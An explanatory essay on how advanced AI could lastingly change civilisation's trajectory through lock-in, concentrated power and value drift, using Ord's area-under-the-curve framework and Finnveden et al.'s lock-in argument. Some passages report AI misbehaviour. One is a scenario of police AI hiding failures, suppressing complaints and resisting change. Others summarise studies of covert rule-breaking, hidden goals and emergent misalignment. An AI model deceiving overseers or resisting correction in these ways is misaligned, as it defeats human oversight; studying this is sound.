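# How advanced AI could change the long-run course of civilisation without a conflict with humans

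## What a trajectory change is, and how it differs from conflict with AI

Advanced AI could change how well civilisation goes for thousands or millions of years even if no AI system ever turns against its owners. Suppose that a few decades from now the leading powers sign a treaty and hand its enforcement to AI systems whose only goal is to make sure everyone keeps it. The systems do exactly that without violence, people grow rich, and most diseases disappear. But the treaty treats minds that run on computers as property, because that suited the signatories at the time, and it has no amendment procedure. A million years later, most minds run on computers and the rule still holds. If the treaty had included one article letting later generations revise it, the same AI systems could have protected a much better world for just as long.

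Civilisation's trajectory is how well things go at each moment over its whole future. It can be drawn as a curve, with time along the bottom and how well things are going up the side. Philosophers who study the far future call a lasting shift in the curve's height a trajectory change. AI might cause one by making today's values or institutions permanent, by leaving power with a few people, by letting competition reshape what anyone cares about, by changing how people form beliefs, or by locking in early decisions about space and digital minds (minds that run on a computer, whether designed or copied from a brain).

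Much of the discussion assumes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which means AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as a human. Transformative AI is a looser term for AI that changes society at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did, regardless of which tasks it can do. The treaty world has transformative AI but no AI takeover, in which AI systems would seize control from humanity against its will.

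An existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, and existential risk is the risk of one. People often take "existential" to mean only "extinction" and overlook the rest of the definition. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now, and strong longtermism is the view that they matter most in the most important decisions. The idea of a trajectory change developed among people who hold one or both of these views, but you can find trajectory changes worth understanding without holding either.

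Lock-in is harder to define. In its plainest sense, used in Cold Takes' *Weak point in most important century lock-in*, it means that key facts about society, such as who holds power or which ideologies dominate, stay fixed indefinitely. In *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025), William MacAskill favours a definition from Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman that avoids making the term a bit too narrow, since it requires only that far fewer long-run outcomes remain likely for some important feature of the world. Suppose that either the United States or China comes to dominate the world once superintelligent AI exists. The winner's form of government might change many times afterwards, but the range of likely futures may still have shrunk a lot when the contest ended. No sharp line separates this kind of lock-in from other large and lasting influences, so MacAskill works mainly with "persistent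 path-dependence", an effect that could easily have gone otherwise, lasts for much of civilisation's future, and predictably changes that future's expected value (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their likelihood).

### A takeover, a dictatorship and a five per cent loss

Whether AI fights humanity and how much value the future loses are separate questions, though it's easy to run them together.

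In a takeover, a superintelligent AI whose goals differ from ours disempowers humanity and creates a future of almost no value. The AI might conserve *Homo sapiens* as people now conserve giant pandas, a comparison made in *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), another Forethought paper, but the result would still be an existential catastrophe.

MacAskill points out that after an AI takeover there would probably still be a growing civilisation, but AI would run it. So anyone who thinks a takeover is bad for the long run has to judge that the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one, which is a judgement about the quality of the far future. If we can make that judgement about AI and humans, MacAskill sees no strong reason why we couldn't make it about American and Chinese hegemony. Two human-run futures may well resemble each other more than either resembles a machine-run one, which would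 make the judgement about AI easier. MacAskill allows for this, but thinks that human-run futures still vary dramatically in value.

A loss as large as one from conflict with AI could happen without any conflict. For example, one person could gain control of AGI that follows orders, use it to govern the whole world, and never give up power. Forethought points out that a ruler who can design the next generation can design it to approve of the regime, and then has no rebels to watch for. *Beyond Existential Risk* notes that the value of such a society could fall anywhere between the worst possible and the best possible. It could be the best possible if the dictator wanted to do good and would give up the regime when that required it. But if the ruler's aims are poor and the regime is stable, the result is an existential catastrophe, even though humanity survives and the AI always obeys.

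*Beyond Existential Risk* gives a stylised example of a lasting but moderate loss. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth. A strong world government would cut the chance of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to zero, but it would also reduce moral and cultural diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, lowering civilisation's value by 5% at all future times. If the future is worth 100 when humanity survives without the government and 0 when it dies out, refusing the government has an expected value of 99, while accepting it guarantees 95. The government is therefore the worse choice even though it minimises the risk of extinction, and hardly anyone living under it would think a disaster had happened. The percentages are invented, so the example shows that a permanent moderate loss can outweigh a small risk of losing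 everything, but not how often we face such a choice.

AI could cause a trajectory change even if nobody seizes power. Suppose the people and firms who create new minds also choose what those minds value, and mostly choose the moral opinions of the day. Max Planck thought that science advances largely because older scientists die and newcomers replace them. If moral progress works in a similar way, a society that designs its successors to agree with it may lose the mechanism by which it would have improved, even if its decisions are well meant.

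The dictatorship and the 5% loss are both ways for AI to alter the long run without fighting humans. Only the 5% loss is a trajectory change in the narrow sense, meaning a lasting change in how good the future is, other than a change in the chance of existential catastrophe. From here on, the term has this narrow sense unless qualified. Philosophers disagree about where a "drastic" loss begins, so a future that reaches 40% of its potential may or may not count as a drastic loss.

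Conflict between humans differs from conflict with AI and falls within this report's subject. If a general seizes the capital with robot soldiers, the general has staged a coup, and the robots are weapons, as tanks were in earlier coups. A war that one side wins because it has better AI, and that spreads the winner's institutions, is also a conflict between humans. Nor is it a takeover if people willingly hand control to AI, which *Beyond Existential Risk* counts as one form that a lock-in moment could take. The cases that are harder to classify are those where people give up control because AI systems persuaded them to, or because rivals who had already done so left them little choice.

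### Where the idea came from

The idea of a trajectory change began with *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003), which estimated how many people the Virgo Supercluster, the region of galaxies that includes our own, could support. It has roughly 10^13 stars, so at ten billion people per star it could support 10^23 people, and every second of delay in settling it forgoes more than ten trillion lives. Bostrom nevertheless concluded that ensuring settlement happens matters far more than hastening it, because galaxies last for billions of years, while our actions could realistically shift the date of settlement by only years or decades. By his estimate, reducing existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years. He argued that for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

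Existential risk already covered more than extinction in that paper. A decade later, Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) described four ways an existential catastrophe could happen. Humanity might die out early. It might survive but never reach technological maturity, the hypothetical point at which no major technology remains to invent, perhaps because a stable world regime blocks further change. It might reach maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way, as when machines without consciousness replace us and leave a wealthy world with no one to enjoy it. Or it might reach maturity in a good state and ruin its prospects later. The 2013 paper also contains Maxipok, the rule of thumb that people acting for the good of humanity as a whole should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Bostrom wrote there of getting onto a good "developmental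 trajectory", but he only meant one likely to avoid such a catastrophe.

*On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*, a doctoral thesis (Beckstead, 2013), distinguished trajectory changes from other ways of doing good. Beckstead pictured the world's trajectory as a collection of graphs over time, including graphs for wealth, happiness, scientific development, and how well things are going overall. Curing a child's blindness has a proximate benefit, since the child can see. It may also move the world along its existing trajectory slightly faster, since a more productive economy reaches the next invention sooner. Edison's light bulb also sped up progress along the existing trajectory, since someone else would have invented it before long. Beckstead used the term "trajectory changes" for effects like that of the US Constitution. A specific group of men wrote it, it could easily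 have been a different document, and it is now hard to change.

Beckstead argued that existential risk is so important because the future could be enormously good, and a risk of x% removes x% of its expected value. Anything else that makes the whole future better by some fraction is important for the same reason, and teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might do that. Beckstead used "trajectory change" broadly, so preventing an existential catastrophe counted as an extreme example. The thesis also acknowledged that the long-run effects of many trajectory changes are impossible to predict, as those of Jesus's life were, so Beckstead leaned towards indirect measures such as better education and better political systems. Much of the later work on AI is an attempt to identify trajectory changes that people could foresee.

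*The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), by Greaves and MacAskill, cites both Bostrom and Beckstead as precedents and aims to derive a similar conclusion from a wider range of moral views. MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future* (2022) narrowed the term "trajectory change". In a comment on *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, MacAskill explained this by treating the value of humanity's future as its average value over time multiplied by its duration. Raising the average is a positive trajectory change, and extending the duration is "ensuring civilisational survival". The two deserve separate names because plausible views rank them differently. Extending the future doesn't help if it is likely to be worthless or worse, and raising the average can achieve little if almost any surviving civilisation would hit a low ceiling on value. A concept that counts only drastic changes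 also suits duration better than average value, because duration may be close to all-or-nothing (a thousand years or billions), while average value could lie anywhere from the best possible to the worst.

On this usage a permanent world dictatorship is a trajectory change, since it lowers the average, even though it can also be an existential catastrophe. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Trajectory change* has yet another wording, a persistent change to total value at every point in the long-term future, and a literal reader would have to include extinction. Anyone comparing two authors on trajectory changes should check which definition each has in mind. (Toby Ord has since given the main possibilities a mathematical form in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*.)

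The Forethought papers apply the idea to AI. In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) separated Surviving, the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe this century, from Flourishing, the expected value of the future if we avoid it, and argued that work on the two is of roughly comparable priority. *Persistent Path-Dependence*, from the same series, tried to show that effects on Flourishing could last. *Beyond Existential Risk* (January 2026) argued directly against Maxipok. Much of this work reflects one author's views, and its reception has been mixed. A review, *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, finds the arguments that such effects could be contingent and persistent surprisingly robust, but objects that MacAskill offers no evidence that they would predictably change the expected value of the future. If the review is right, this is a serious gap, because even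 a permanent effect gives us no reason to prefer one action to another if we can't predict how it would change the future's value.

### Five areas where AI's effects might last

Clarke and Whittlestone had already asked the more open question of which parts of society AI could change permanently. *A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI* (2022) defined the far future as starting a surprisingly long time after the relevant decision, say a hundred years. It sorted the literature into science, cooperation, power, epistemics (how people form and check beliefs) and values.

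AI that automates research could end disease, or it could help someone with little expertise to engineer a pathogen, and faster discovery of any kind leaves regulators further behind. Machine translation and better ways of making credible commitments might help states to cooperate, while automated border patrols might accidentally start firing on one another. Power could become concentrated without anyone intending harm. If AI does nearly all the work, most people can no longer trade labour for income, and whoever owns the machines controls the future. AI could also help people to reason about hard questions, including ethical ones, or rival groups could use AI persuasion tools that split the public into communities that no longer trust any common source.

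On values, Clarke and Whittlestone observe that competition has shaped history more than anyone's plans have. Japan, for example, largely eliminated firearms and kept a samurai-dominated order for over two hundred years, until the threat of Western colonisation in the 1850s forced it to readopt firearms. AI might improve cooperation enough to weaken this competitive pressure. It might also remove a lower limit on wellbeing, because digital minds may not need the minimum that biological workers need to go on competing.

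The survey leaves the net effect on science open, describes the current path as bad for conflict, and reports more cause for fear than hope in epistemics. It finds many routes to concentrated power but little analysis of the long-term effects, and hardly any literature on how AI could lastingly reduce inequality. It assigns no probabilities, so it can't rank the possibilities, but it makes a good case that several routes don't require AGI.

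The line between a trajectory change and a conflict with AI is blurred. In a scenario that Clarke and Whittlestone adapt from the researcher Paul Christiano, an AI takeover looks like a successful public service until near the end. Police forces adopt AI systems trained to minimise reported crime. Reported crime falls, and everyone comes to depend on the systems. But the systems increasingly lower the number by hiding failures and suppressing complaints, and eventually they resist any attempt to change them.

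When the survey appeared, its examples of AI at work included GPT-3. In November 2026, after eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data, the evaluation group METR estimated that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (the plausible range is 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed some 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes that Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public version. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* points out that faster development leaves less time to check each model before it helps to build the next. It also leaves less time to draft the rules that such systems might one day enforce.

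## How to measure a change to the long-run future

The bioweapons example was easy to settle because the 1% risk and the 5% loss were both percentages of the whole future. It's harder to compare either with curing ageing ten years early, or with a slightly faster rate of invention for ever. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, the philosopher Toby Ord compares them all by measuring how much area each change adds or removes under the trajectory curve.

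### The area under the curve

Write v(t) for the value of civilisation at time t, in units per year. Today is time 0, so today's value is v0. Civilisation ends at time τ (the Greek letter tau), when its value is vτ. The total value of the future, V, is the area under the curve from today until τ. That equals the average value per year, v̄, times the number of years:

V = ∫ v(t) dt = v̄τ

For a classical utilitarian, the height of the curve at any moment would be all the happiness in the world minus all the suffering. Other people might add something for knowledge, art or ecosystems, or subtract something for inequality.

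Suppose that civilisation lasts another million years, about the lifespan of a typical species. Suppose also that its value is 1 unit a year today, averages 100 units a year over the whole future, and is 150 units a year at the end. Then V is 100 million units, and the coming century, at roughly 1 unit a year, makes up a millionth of it. These numbers are invented, but they are enough to show how different changes compare.

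The area is meaningful only if we can at least roughly quantify value and add it up. Value must also be separable across time, which means that we can date each bit of value to a moment and add up the moments without asking how they relate to one another. Many views in population ethics meet these conditions, including the total view, on which an extra happy life makes the world better, and critical-level views, on which an extra life must be better than some threshold to count as an improvement. But someone who cares about the average wellbeing of everyone who will ever live can't use the method, because the effect of one more person on that average depends on everybody else in history. Someone who thinks that each new person matters less the more people there have already been can't use it either. Separability also excludes the view that a history that starts badly and improves is better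 than the same years in reverse order.

The area under the curve measures only amounts of value, and Ord accepts that this leaves out some of morality. For example, if it's wrong to bind later generations to a constitution they never agreed to, however well things turn out, the area doesn't include that wrong.

The method also gives a year of happiness the same weight whenever it occurs. Economists usually discount future benefits instead, and at 1% a year a benefit a thousand years away counts for less than a twenty-thousandth of the same benefit now. Ord considers four reasons for discounting. A pound matters less to our richer descendants than to us, but the curve already measures value rather than money. People may be impatient for benefits to themselves, but experiments suggest that they are roughly indifferent to timing when the benefit goes to someone else. There is a real risk that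 nobody will be around to enjoy a benefit, which Ord would handle by assigning probabilities to different futures. Finally, undiscounted sums can become infinite, which Ord avoids by considering only futures that end.

### Four ways to change the curve

An advancement shifts the future curve to the left, so that civilisation reaches every later stage sooner. Suppose the shift is one year and the date of the end stays the same, perhaps because an asteroid causes it. We skip the coming year, live through everything that would have followed it, and have an extra year at the end. The value of the advancement is therefore the value of the extra year minus the value of the skipped one. If value changes slowly around both dates, the skipped slice has an area of about v0δt and the extra slice about vτδt, where δt is the size of the shift. The difference is (vτ − v0)δt, or 149 units in the example.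 The shape and length of the curve between the two dates don't affect this result.

The end might move too. If what finally destroys us is a technology of our own, then reaching every stage a year sooner means reaching that technology a year sooner. We get no extra year to make up for the one we skipped, so the advancement is worth −v0δt, which is −1. (Anyone who thinks that the suffering of farmed animals outweighs everything good in the world today would put v0 below zero, and would be glad to skip the year.)

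A speed-up makes progress permanently faster. With a 1% speed-up, we do in 100 years what would have taken 101, which compresses the curve horizontally by a factor γ of 1.01. In the example, we would get through the whole default future in about 990,100 years. If the end date is fixed, that leaves about 9,900 years at around the final value of 150, and the future gains about 495,000 units. In general, the gain is (vτ − v̄)(1 − 1/γ)τ, so this kind of speed-up helps only if the final value vτ is higher than the average v̄. If the end date comes proportionally earlier too, we pass through all the same stages but spend less time at each. The change is then −v̄(1 − 1/γ)τ, a loss of about 990,000 units.

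A gain raises the curve by the same amount, δv, at every moment, and is worth δv·τ. Saving a species for good might be a gain, if its value depends only on how long it lasts. A gain of 1 unit a year permanently adds as much value each year as the whole world has today, even though it is small next to an average of 100.

An enhancement raises the curve by the same percentage at every moment. Multiplying v(t) by a factor γ adds (γ − 1)v̄τ to the total value. If a better moral understanding led people to make everything 1% better for ever, that would be a 1% enhancement.

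| Change | If the end date is fixed | If the end moves too |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One-year advancement | +149 | −1 |
| 1% speed-up | about +495,000 | about −990,000 |
| Gain of 1 unit a year | +1,000,000 | timing unaffected |
| 1% enhancement | +1,000,000 | timing unaffected |
| One percentage point less near-term extinction risk | +1,000,000 | timing unaffected |

Each change has an opposite (a delay, a slow-down, a loss or a diminution), and the same formulas apply with the sign or the factor changed. The world government in the bioweapons example caused a diminution of 5%.

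### Comparing these with existential risk

Reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a million units because it raises the chance of getting the full 100 million by one percentage point. For simplicity, Ord assumes that the catastrophe happens now or not at all, and that the future after it is worthless. If a tenth of the value survived, the reduction would be worth only a tenth less.

There is a wrinkle, which is that the other changes in the table pay off only if we survive. If our chance of surviving is 80%, a 1% enhancement has an expected value of 800,000, while raising the chance to 81% is still worth a million. Ord therefore measures a cut in risk by the factor by which it multiplies our chance of survival. Here that's 81/80, or 1.0125, and it does as much for the expected value of the future as a 1.25% enhancement. To choose between an enhancement and a cut in risk, you only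 need to know which has the larger factor. (Whether the two are really separate kinds of work is a further dispute.)

The ranking of the other changes depends heavily on the invented numbers. If the future lasts a billion years instead of a million, a one-year advancement is still worth 149, while the value of everything else in the table rises a thousandfold. If the future is long but never gets better than today, advancements and speed-ups with a fixed end are worth nothing. A 1% enhancement and a percentage point of risk both drop to 10,000, and a gain of 1 unit a year is still worth a million.

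How high the curve could go depends partly on ethics. The Milky Way has more than 100 billion planets. Filling them with people would raise v̄ enormously on the total view, but perhaps hardly at all on a view where extra population adds little value.

The formulas also help explain Bostrom's 2003 claim that reducing risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than ten million years. If a civilisation spends most of its time on a high plateau, raising its chance of survival by one percentage point is worth roughly as much as an advancement of 1% of its lifespan. For a civilisation that lasts a billion years, that's ten million years.

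### Faster growth and better institutions

Faster growth is probably the effect people most expect from AI, but it may do surprisingly little for the long-run future. A change is a true speed-up only if it wouldn't have happened otherwise. The agricultural and industrial revolutions both look like speed-ups, and transformative AI might be another. But people in at least five parts of the world invented farming independently, so the first farmers probably only brought it forward. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate, since it appeared only once. Several companies in more than one country are now trying to build AGI. If one of them succeeds six months before the next would have, the result is at most a six-month advancement, worth about 75 units in the example.

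If AI did much more than that, fitting a century of progress into ten years before the old pace returned, the result would be a 90-year advancement, worth at most about 13,400 units. A rise in extinction risk of just over 0.01 percentage points would cancel that gain.

Better values and institutions can be worth far more, because their effects can grow with both the length and the height of the curve. For example, the harm done by the treaty that treats digital minds as property grows with the number of such minds, so ending that rule would be closer to an enhancement than to a gain. A rule that protects one coral reef for ever would be a gain, because the reef is worth the same however large civilisation becomes.

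An improvement may add less value than it seems to, because somebody might have made it later anyway. Suppose a reform makes everything 1% better, but people would otherwise have adopted it a thousand years from now. If value stays near today's level over that time, the reform is worth about 10 units instead of a million, which is less than a one-year advancement. Ord thinks this is a serious challenge for many proposed enhancements, and that lock-in is one of the best answers. If the values that guide civilisation become fixed at some date, improving them before then could have a lasting effect. The problem is smaller for work on existential risk, because existential catastrophes are irreversible by definition.

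AI may also be too big a change for these formulas. Ord confined the chapter to small changes. The formulas for gains and enhancements hold for changes of any size, but the one for advancements assumes that value hardly changes over the years we skip, which could easily be false of the decades around the arrival of AGI.

### Does faster progress bring the end closer?

The usual argument for progress is that life has been getting better, so reaching each stage a year sooner would make life better in nearly every future year. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord objects that this ignores the timing of humanity's end. If an advancement also brings the end forward by a year, its only overall effect is to lose us a year. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving, where you reach the best songs sooner but hear one song fewer.

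Civilisation could plausibly end at a fixed date or at one that depends on progress. The sun could burn out, or a supervolcano could erupt, regardless of how advanced we are. Nuclear war, exhausted resources and a slow build-up of bureaucracy all seem to depend on how far civilisation has developed. The same distinction applies to endings other than extinction. If a global totalitarian regime is going to make life permanently worse than it is now, faster progress may or may not bring that regime sooner, and that difference is what matters. Ord argues that historians' evidence that progress has improved people's lives can't settle whether progress also shortens our future, but he doesn't claim that progress is bad.

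Ord finds promising the reply that a small chance of a fixed end date may be enough to make an advancement good on average. If p is that chance, it must be greater than v0/vτ, the ratio of present value to final value. This means p must be above 10% if the final years are ten times as good as the present, and above 1 in 150 in the worked example. Anyone who expects a very good future can therefore probably stop worrying about whether an advancement is good or bad. Its size is still a problem, since it is worth at most 149 units in the example. Speed-ups have much more at stake but are harder to defend this way, because the same reasoning compares the final value with the average value instead of today's. In the example, p would have to be above two-thirds.

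The other main reply is that faster progress might make us safer. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) starts with a model in which the yearly chance of catastrophe depends only on how advanced technology is. The total risk is then the yearly risk at each level of technology multiplied by the time we spend there, added up over all the levels. Faster progress shortens the time at each level. If the yearly risk eventually falls towards zero quickly enough for long-term survival to be possible, faster progress makes survival more likely. If it doesn't, catastrophe will happen eventually at any speed, so faster progress can't make it more likely. Stopping progress for ever would make catastrophe nearly certain, because even a tiny yearly risk adds up. A disaster that sent the world back to 1924 might lower the yearly risk for a while, but we would then have to live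 through the nuclear standoffs again.

A richer society will also give up more for safety, because it gains less from extra consumption and has more to lose. The yearly risk could therefore rise and then fall, even if every new technology is more dangerous than the last. In the newest version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

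This is a good argument against slowing everything down, but a weaker one for hurrying AI, because AI resembles several of the exceptions that Trammell and Aschenbrenner list. The argument works best when the danger comes from having a technology. When the danger comes from developing new ones, speed may make no difference, or may make things worse if running many risky experiments at once makes each more dangerous. The argument also depends on safety measures keeping up. In one of their examples, technology accelerates while safety policies improve on a fixed timetable, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. A world where AI speeds up research much more than legislation could resemble that example. The benefits of wealth also depend on governments spending sensibly on safety, which other researchers dispute.

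*AI acceleration*, an essay in the newsletter *Faster, Please!*, uses Trammell and Aschenbrenner's 2024 paper to suggest that slowing AI may be the biggest risk. But Trammell and Aschenbrenner say their result is not an argument against regulating the use of risky technologies.

The model's catastrophes are also limited to extinction and equally complete losses of welfare, so a civilisation that survives for ever under mediocre institutions counts as a success. Even if the model is right about survival, faster progress could make the future worse. Suppose that getting AI ten years sooner also means that our values become fixed after ten years' less moral progress. The advancement is worth 1,490 units, but if the lost moral progress makes the future just 0.002% worse, we lose 2,000 units.

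For that reason, Ord puts more hope in differential progress, advancing some kinds of progress relative to others. Moral and institutional progress are good candidates to advance. Ord admits the uncomfortable implication that if advancing everything would be bad but advancing some parts would be good, then advancing only the remaining parts is probably even worse, and we might even want to delay some science and technology.

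### What delay costs

With a fixed end, a ten-year pause in all progress would still lose about 1,490 units in the worked example. A permanent pause would be almost as bad as extinction, because a civilisation that stayed at today's level for the full million years would produce 1 million units instead of 100 million. If a ten-year pause had even a 1-in-1,000 chance of becoming permanent, the expected loss from that chance would be 99,000 units, more than sixty times the loss from the ten years themselves. The pause would then have to cut extinction risk by about a tenth of a percentage point to be worthwhile. That may not be hard to achieve if AI is as dangerous as many researchers fear, but anyone designing a pause should care more about how it ends than about how long it lasts. Ord agrees that progress could be better than stasis even if speeding it up is pointless.

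The harm from delay looks very different if you count only people who are already alive. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) points out that around 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligent AI might cure ageing and most diseases. Suppose the average person has 40 years left without it, but would have 1,400 with it because their death rate would be that of a healthy 20-year-old. Then launching it immediately gives people more expected years of life than never launching it, as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. If the cures added only 20 years, that chance would have to be below a third.

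Few people propose never building advanced AI, though, and Bostrom also asks how long to wait when waiting makes it safer. The best delay depends on the starting risk and on how quickly safety research reduces it, but in many versions of his model it's a few months or years. In many of them, the best plan is to reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, since researchers learn fastest when they can study the actual system. The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *full speed ahead*, treats the paper as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in present circumstances.

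Bostrom left the interests of future generations for later work, but including them greatly lowers the reduction in AI risk needed to justify a delay. In the simple version of the model, an average person has about a 1-in-40 chance of dying during each year of waiting. If the risk from AI starts at 20%, another year's delay is worth it only if it cuts that risk by around two percentage points. In the worked example, which counts everyone in the next million years, a cut of about 1 in 670,000 is enough.

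## How AI could preserve goals and institutions for very long periods

In the worked example, a reform that made everything 1% better for the whole million years was worth a million units. If people would have adopted it anyway a thousand years later, it was worth only about ten, because it improved only the first thousand years, when civilisation produces about 1 unit a year instead of the long-run average of 100. So it matters a lot whether anything people set up now could last the full million years. History isn't encouraging, since no state has lasted even 10,000 years.

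The most detailed argument that AGI could preserve goals and institutions for very long periods is *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. They argue that people with AGI could build institutions that competently pursue almost any chosen goal for at least millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. The goal might be to keep major decisions democratic, to enforce a ban on some weapon, to make sure everyone reveres a particular religion, or to always do what a certain group of people would have wanted. The AI only needs to be about as capable as a person, though developing the right kind might take a while after AGI arrives.

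The argument is mainly about what is feasible, not what is likely. Finnveden and colleagues accept that hardly anyone may want an institution that its founders couldn't later change, and that people who think for long enough may end up with similar values, whatever values they start with.

### Why regimes have ended so far

Outsiders have ended many states. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" fell after 12 years, when it lost a world war, and the Aztec empire lasted about a century before the conquistadors and their local allies invaded. Outsiders can also unsettle a regime just by doing well. The economist Bryan Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost faith in their system because they could see richer and happier societies abroad. A world government would have no outsiders, at least on Earth. No world government has ever existed, but Finnveden and colleagues point out that the technology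 to run one is so recent that this is only weak evidence against a future one.

People disagree more about how much ageing limits a dictator's rule. Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China, and puts the chance that an immortal Stalin would still be ruling Russia at 80%. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford, disagrees. In the podcast interview *Oxford's Anders Sandberg on solar flares, the annual risk of nuclear war* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018), he described a statistical model of how a leader's age affects the chance of losing power. In the model, removing ageing added only four years to the average dictator's rule of about 12 years. New dictators are in the most danger because they still have many enemies. The danger falls as they get rid of rivals, then slowly rises again, partly because of age. Relatively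 few dictators die at home in bed, and most are brought down by the people around them.

The political scientist Jacob Nyrup reports that the average age of dictators has risen from 55 to 65 since 1950, while that of democratic leaders has stayed at around 55. Medical advances are one possible reason, but dictators may also have become better at avoiding removal.

Four years is an average, though, and a single exception could be enough for lock-in. If one in fifty ageless dictators ruled for a thousand years, that would add about twenty years to the average, but historical records can't include such a case because every past ruler aged. The estimate also assumes that the dictator would still face the same threat from ambitious generals.

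AI could replace a regime's generals, soldiers and police. Coups usually need some of these people to join in or stand aside, so if loyal AI systems did their jobs, plotters would have nobody to recruit. A rebellion might still succeed unless the AI forces were strong enough to defeat it. Ending ageing may therefore do little by itself to prolong a dictator's rule, but it may prolong it a lot if the dictator no longer needs human supporters.

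New technology has also changed what societies value. Farming brought people into larger groups and favoured hierarchy, and the printing press helped Protestantism spread. This source of change would disappear at technological maturity. It could stop mattering earlier, because a new invention is unlikely to overturn an already dominant coalition with as many loyal AI systems as it wants. Finnveden and colleagues use these causes, which they don't present as a complete list, to show that the instability of past states is weak evidence about states with AGI.

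### Storing the goal

The people who wrote the Bible still influence the world through its text, but nobody can ask them about later developments such as gene editing. An institution with AGI could store minds as well as texts. If whole-brain emulation (running a copy of a particular person's brain on a computer) becomes possible, the institution's founders could leave copies of themselves to answer questions. Otherwise, they could train an AI to understand what they want by discussing edge cases with it at length and giving it a huge amount of data about themselves.

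A stored mind is a very large file, and files get damaged. The simplest protection is to keep several copies and go by the majority. Suppose there are three copies, and each independently has a probability p = 0.001 of failing on any given day. The majority fails only if two or three of them fail:

3p²(1 − p) + p³ ≈ 0.000003

Suppose an AI system keeps three copies of its goals, and each copy has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming corrupted on any given day. The chance that a majority become corrupted on the same day is about 3 in a million, over 300 times lower than the risk for a single copy. Even with daily repairs, the majority would still fail about once every 900 years, which is too often to preserve the goals for a million years. With nine copies, the chance of even one such failure in a million years is about 1 in 20,000.

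Real hardware is far more reliable than that. Suppose that computer memory accidentally flips 15 bits in every trillion each day. If an institution keeps five copies of each bit and corrects the copies daily, a petabyte of data (a million gigabytes) has about a 99.99% chance of lasting a billion years without a single error. Engineers also have more efficient codes than repetition.

The institution can protect calculations in the same way, by splitting a computation into parts, running each part on several machines, and passing on the most common answer. For a computation with w steps, the number of machines needed for each part grows only in proportion to log w, so even very large computations remain feasible.

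All this assumes that failures are independent. If a meteor hits a building, every copy in it fails at once. The institution therefore needs to keep copies in distant places and replace each one soon after losing it. Then only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate campaign could wipe out the goal.

### Finding staff who share the goal

Institutions today rely on people, who have goals of their own, such as status, sex and survival. AI staff could in principle care only about the institution's goal. Their makers could test them in many simulated crises, and might be able to read their thoughts directly.

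Nobody yet knows how to reliably give an AI system a chosen goal, which is known as the alignment problem. Finnveden and colleagues think that a lasting institution would face an easier version of it, because human-level AI would be enough. If the institution already dominated the world, it could ban rival AI systems, so its own could be slow and expensive. The institution could also tolerate small errors. An AI that enforces a weapons ban doesn't have to treat every borderline case as its founders would have, as long as it stops flagrant violations and never deliberately works against the institution.

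Experiments in 2025 gave some idea of how well the methods of the time could prevent covert rule-breaking and detect hidden goals. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3 model not to break rules covertly, and the rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model often detected that it was being tested, and they couldn't rule out that this explained part of the improvement. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues deliberately trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, while the one without that access failed.

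These results don't refute the argument, because companies developed the methods in a hurry, and an institution with no rivals could spend centuries on them. The results are more worrying if somebody sets up a lasting institution soon after AGI arrives, because it might perfectly preserve a slightly wrong version of its founders' goals.

Never solving alignment probably wouldn't prevent lock-in. Finnveden and colleagues expect that misaligned AI would then likely run the world, rather than human society continuing as before.

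### Keeping the goal from drifting

Error correction can prevent accidental changes to a file, but it can't prevent a mind from changing as it learns. People's values shift with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. AI systems don't get hungry, but they have to learn if they are going to run anything in a changing world. Learning might not change an AI's goal if the goal were separate from everything else the AI knows. Human values don't seem to be separate in this way, since they are mixed up with our habits and intuitions.

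The language models of 2025 didn't seem to work like that either. Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. This narrow training also changed how the model behaved outside coding. On a set of unrelated questions, it gave misaligned answers about a fifth of the time, including the claim that AI should enslave humans.

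*AGI and Lock-in* therefore describes ways to keep an institution stable even if its individual AI systems drift. Suppose the goal is to keep the world democratic, and 10,000 years from now people can copy themselves. The institution's AI officials must decide whether each copy gets a vote, but they have spent centuries in a world the founders never saw, and their idea of democracy may have changed. So the institution starts up the original AI from storage, tells it only what it needs to know, and asks for a ruling. Because any briefing could slant the answer, the institution runs many instances of the original and gives each the facts and arguments in a different order. Some instances can criticise the briefings before they all discuss the question and vote.

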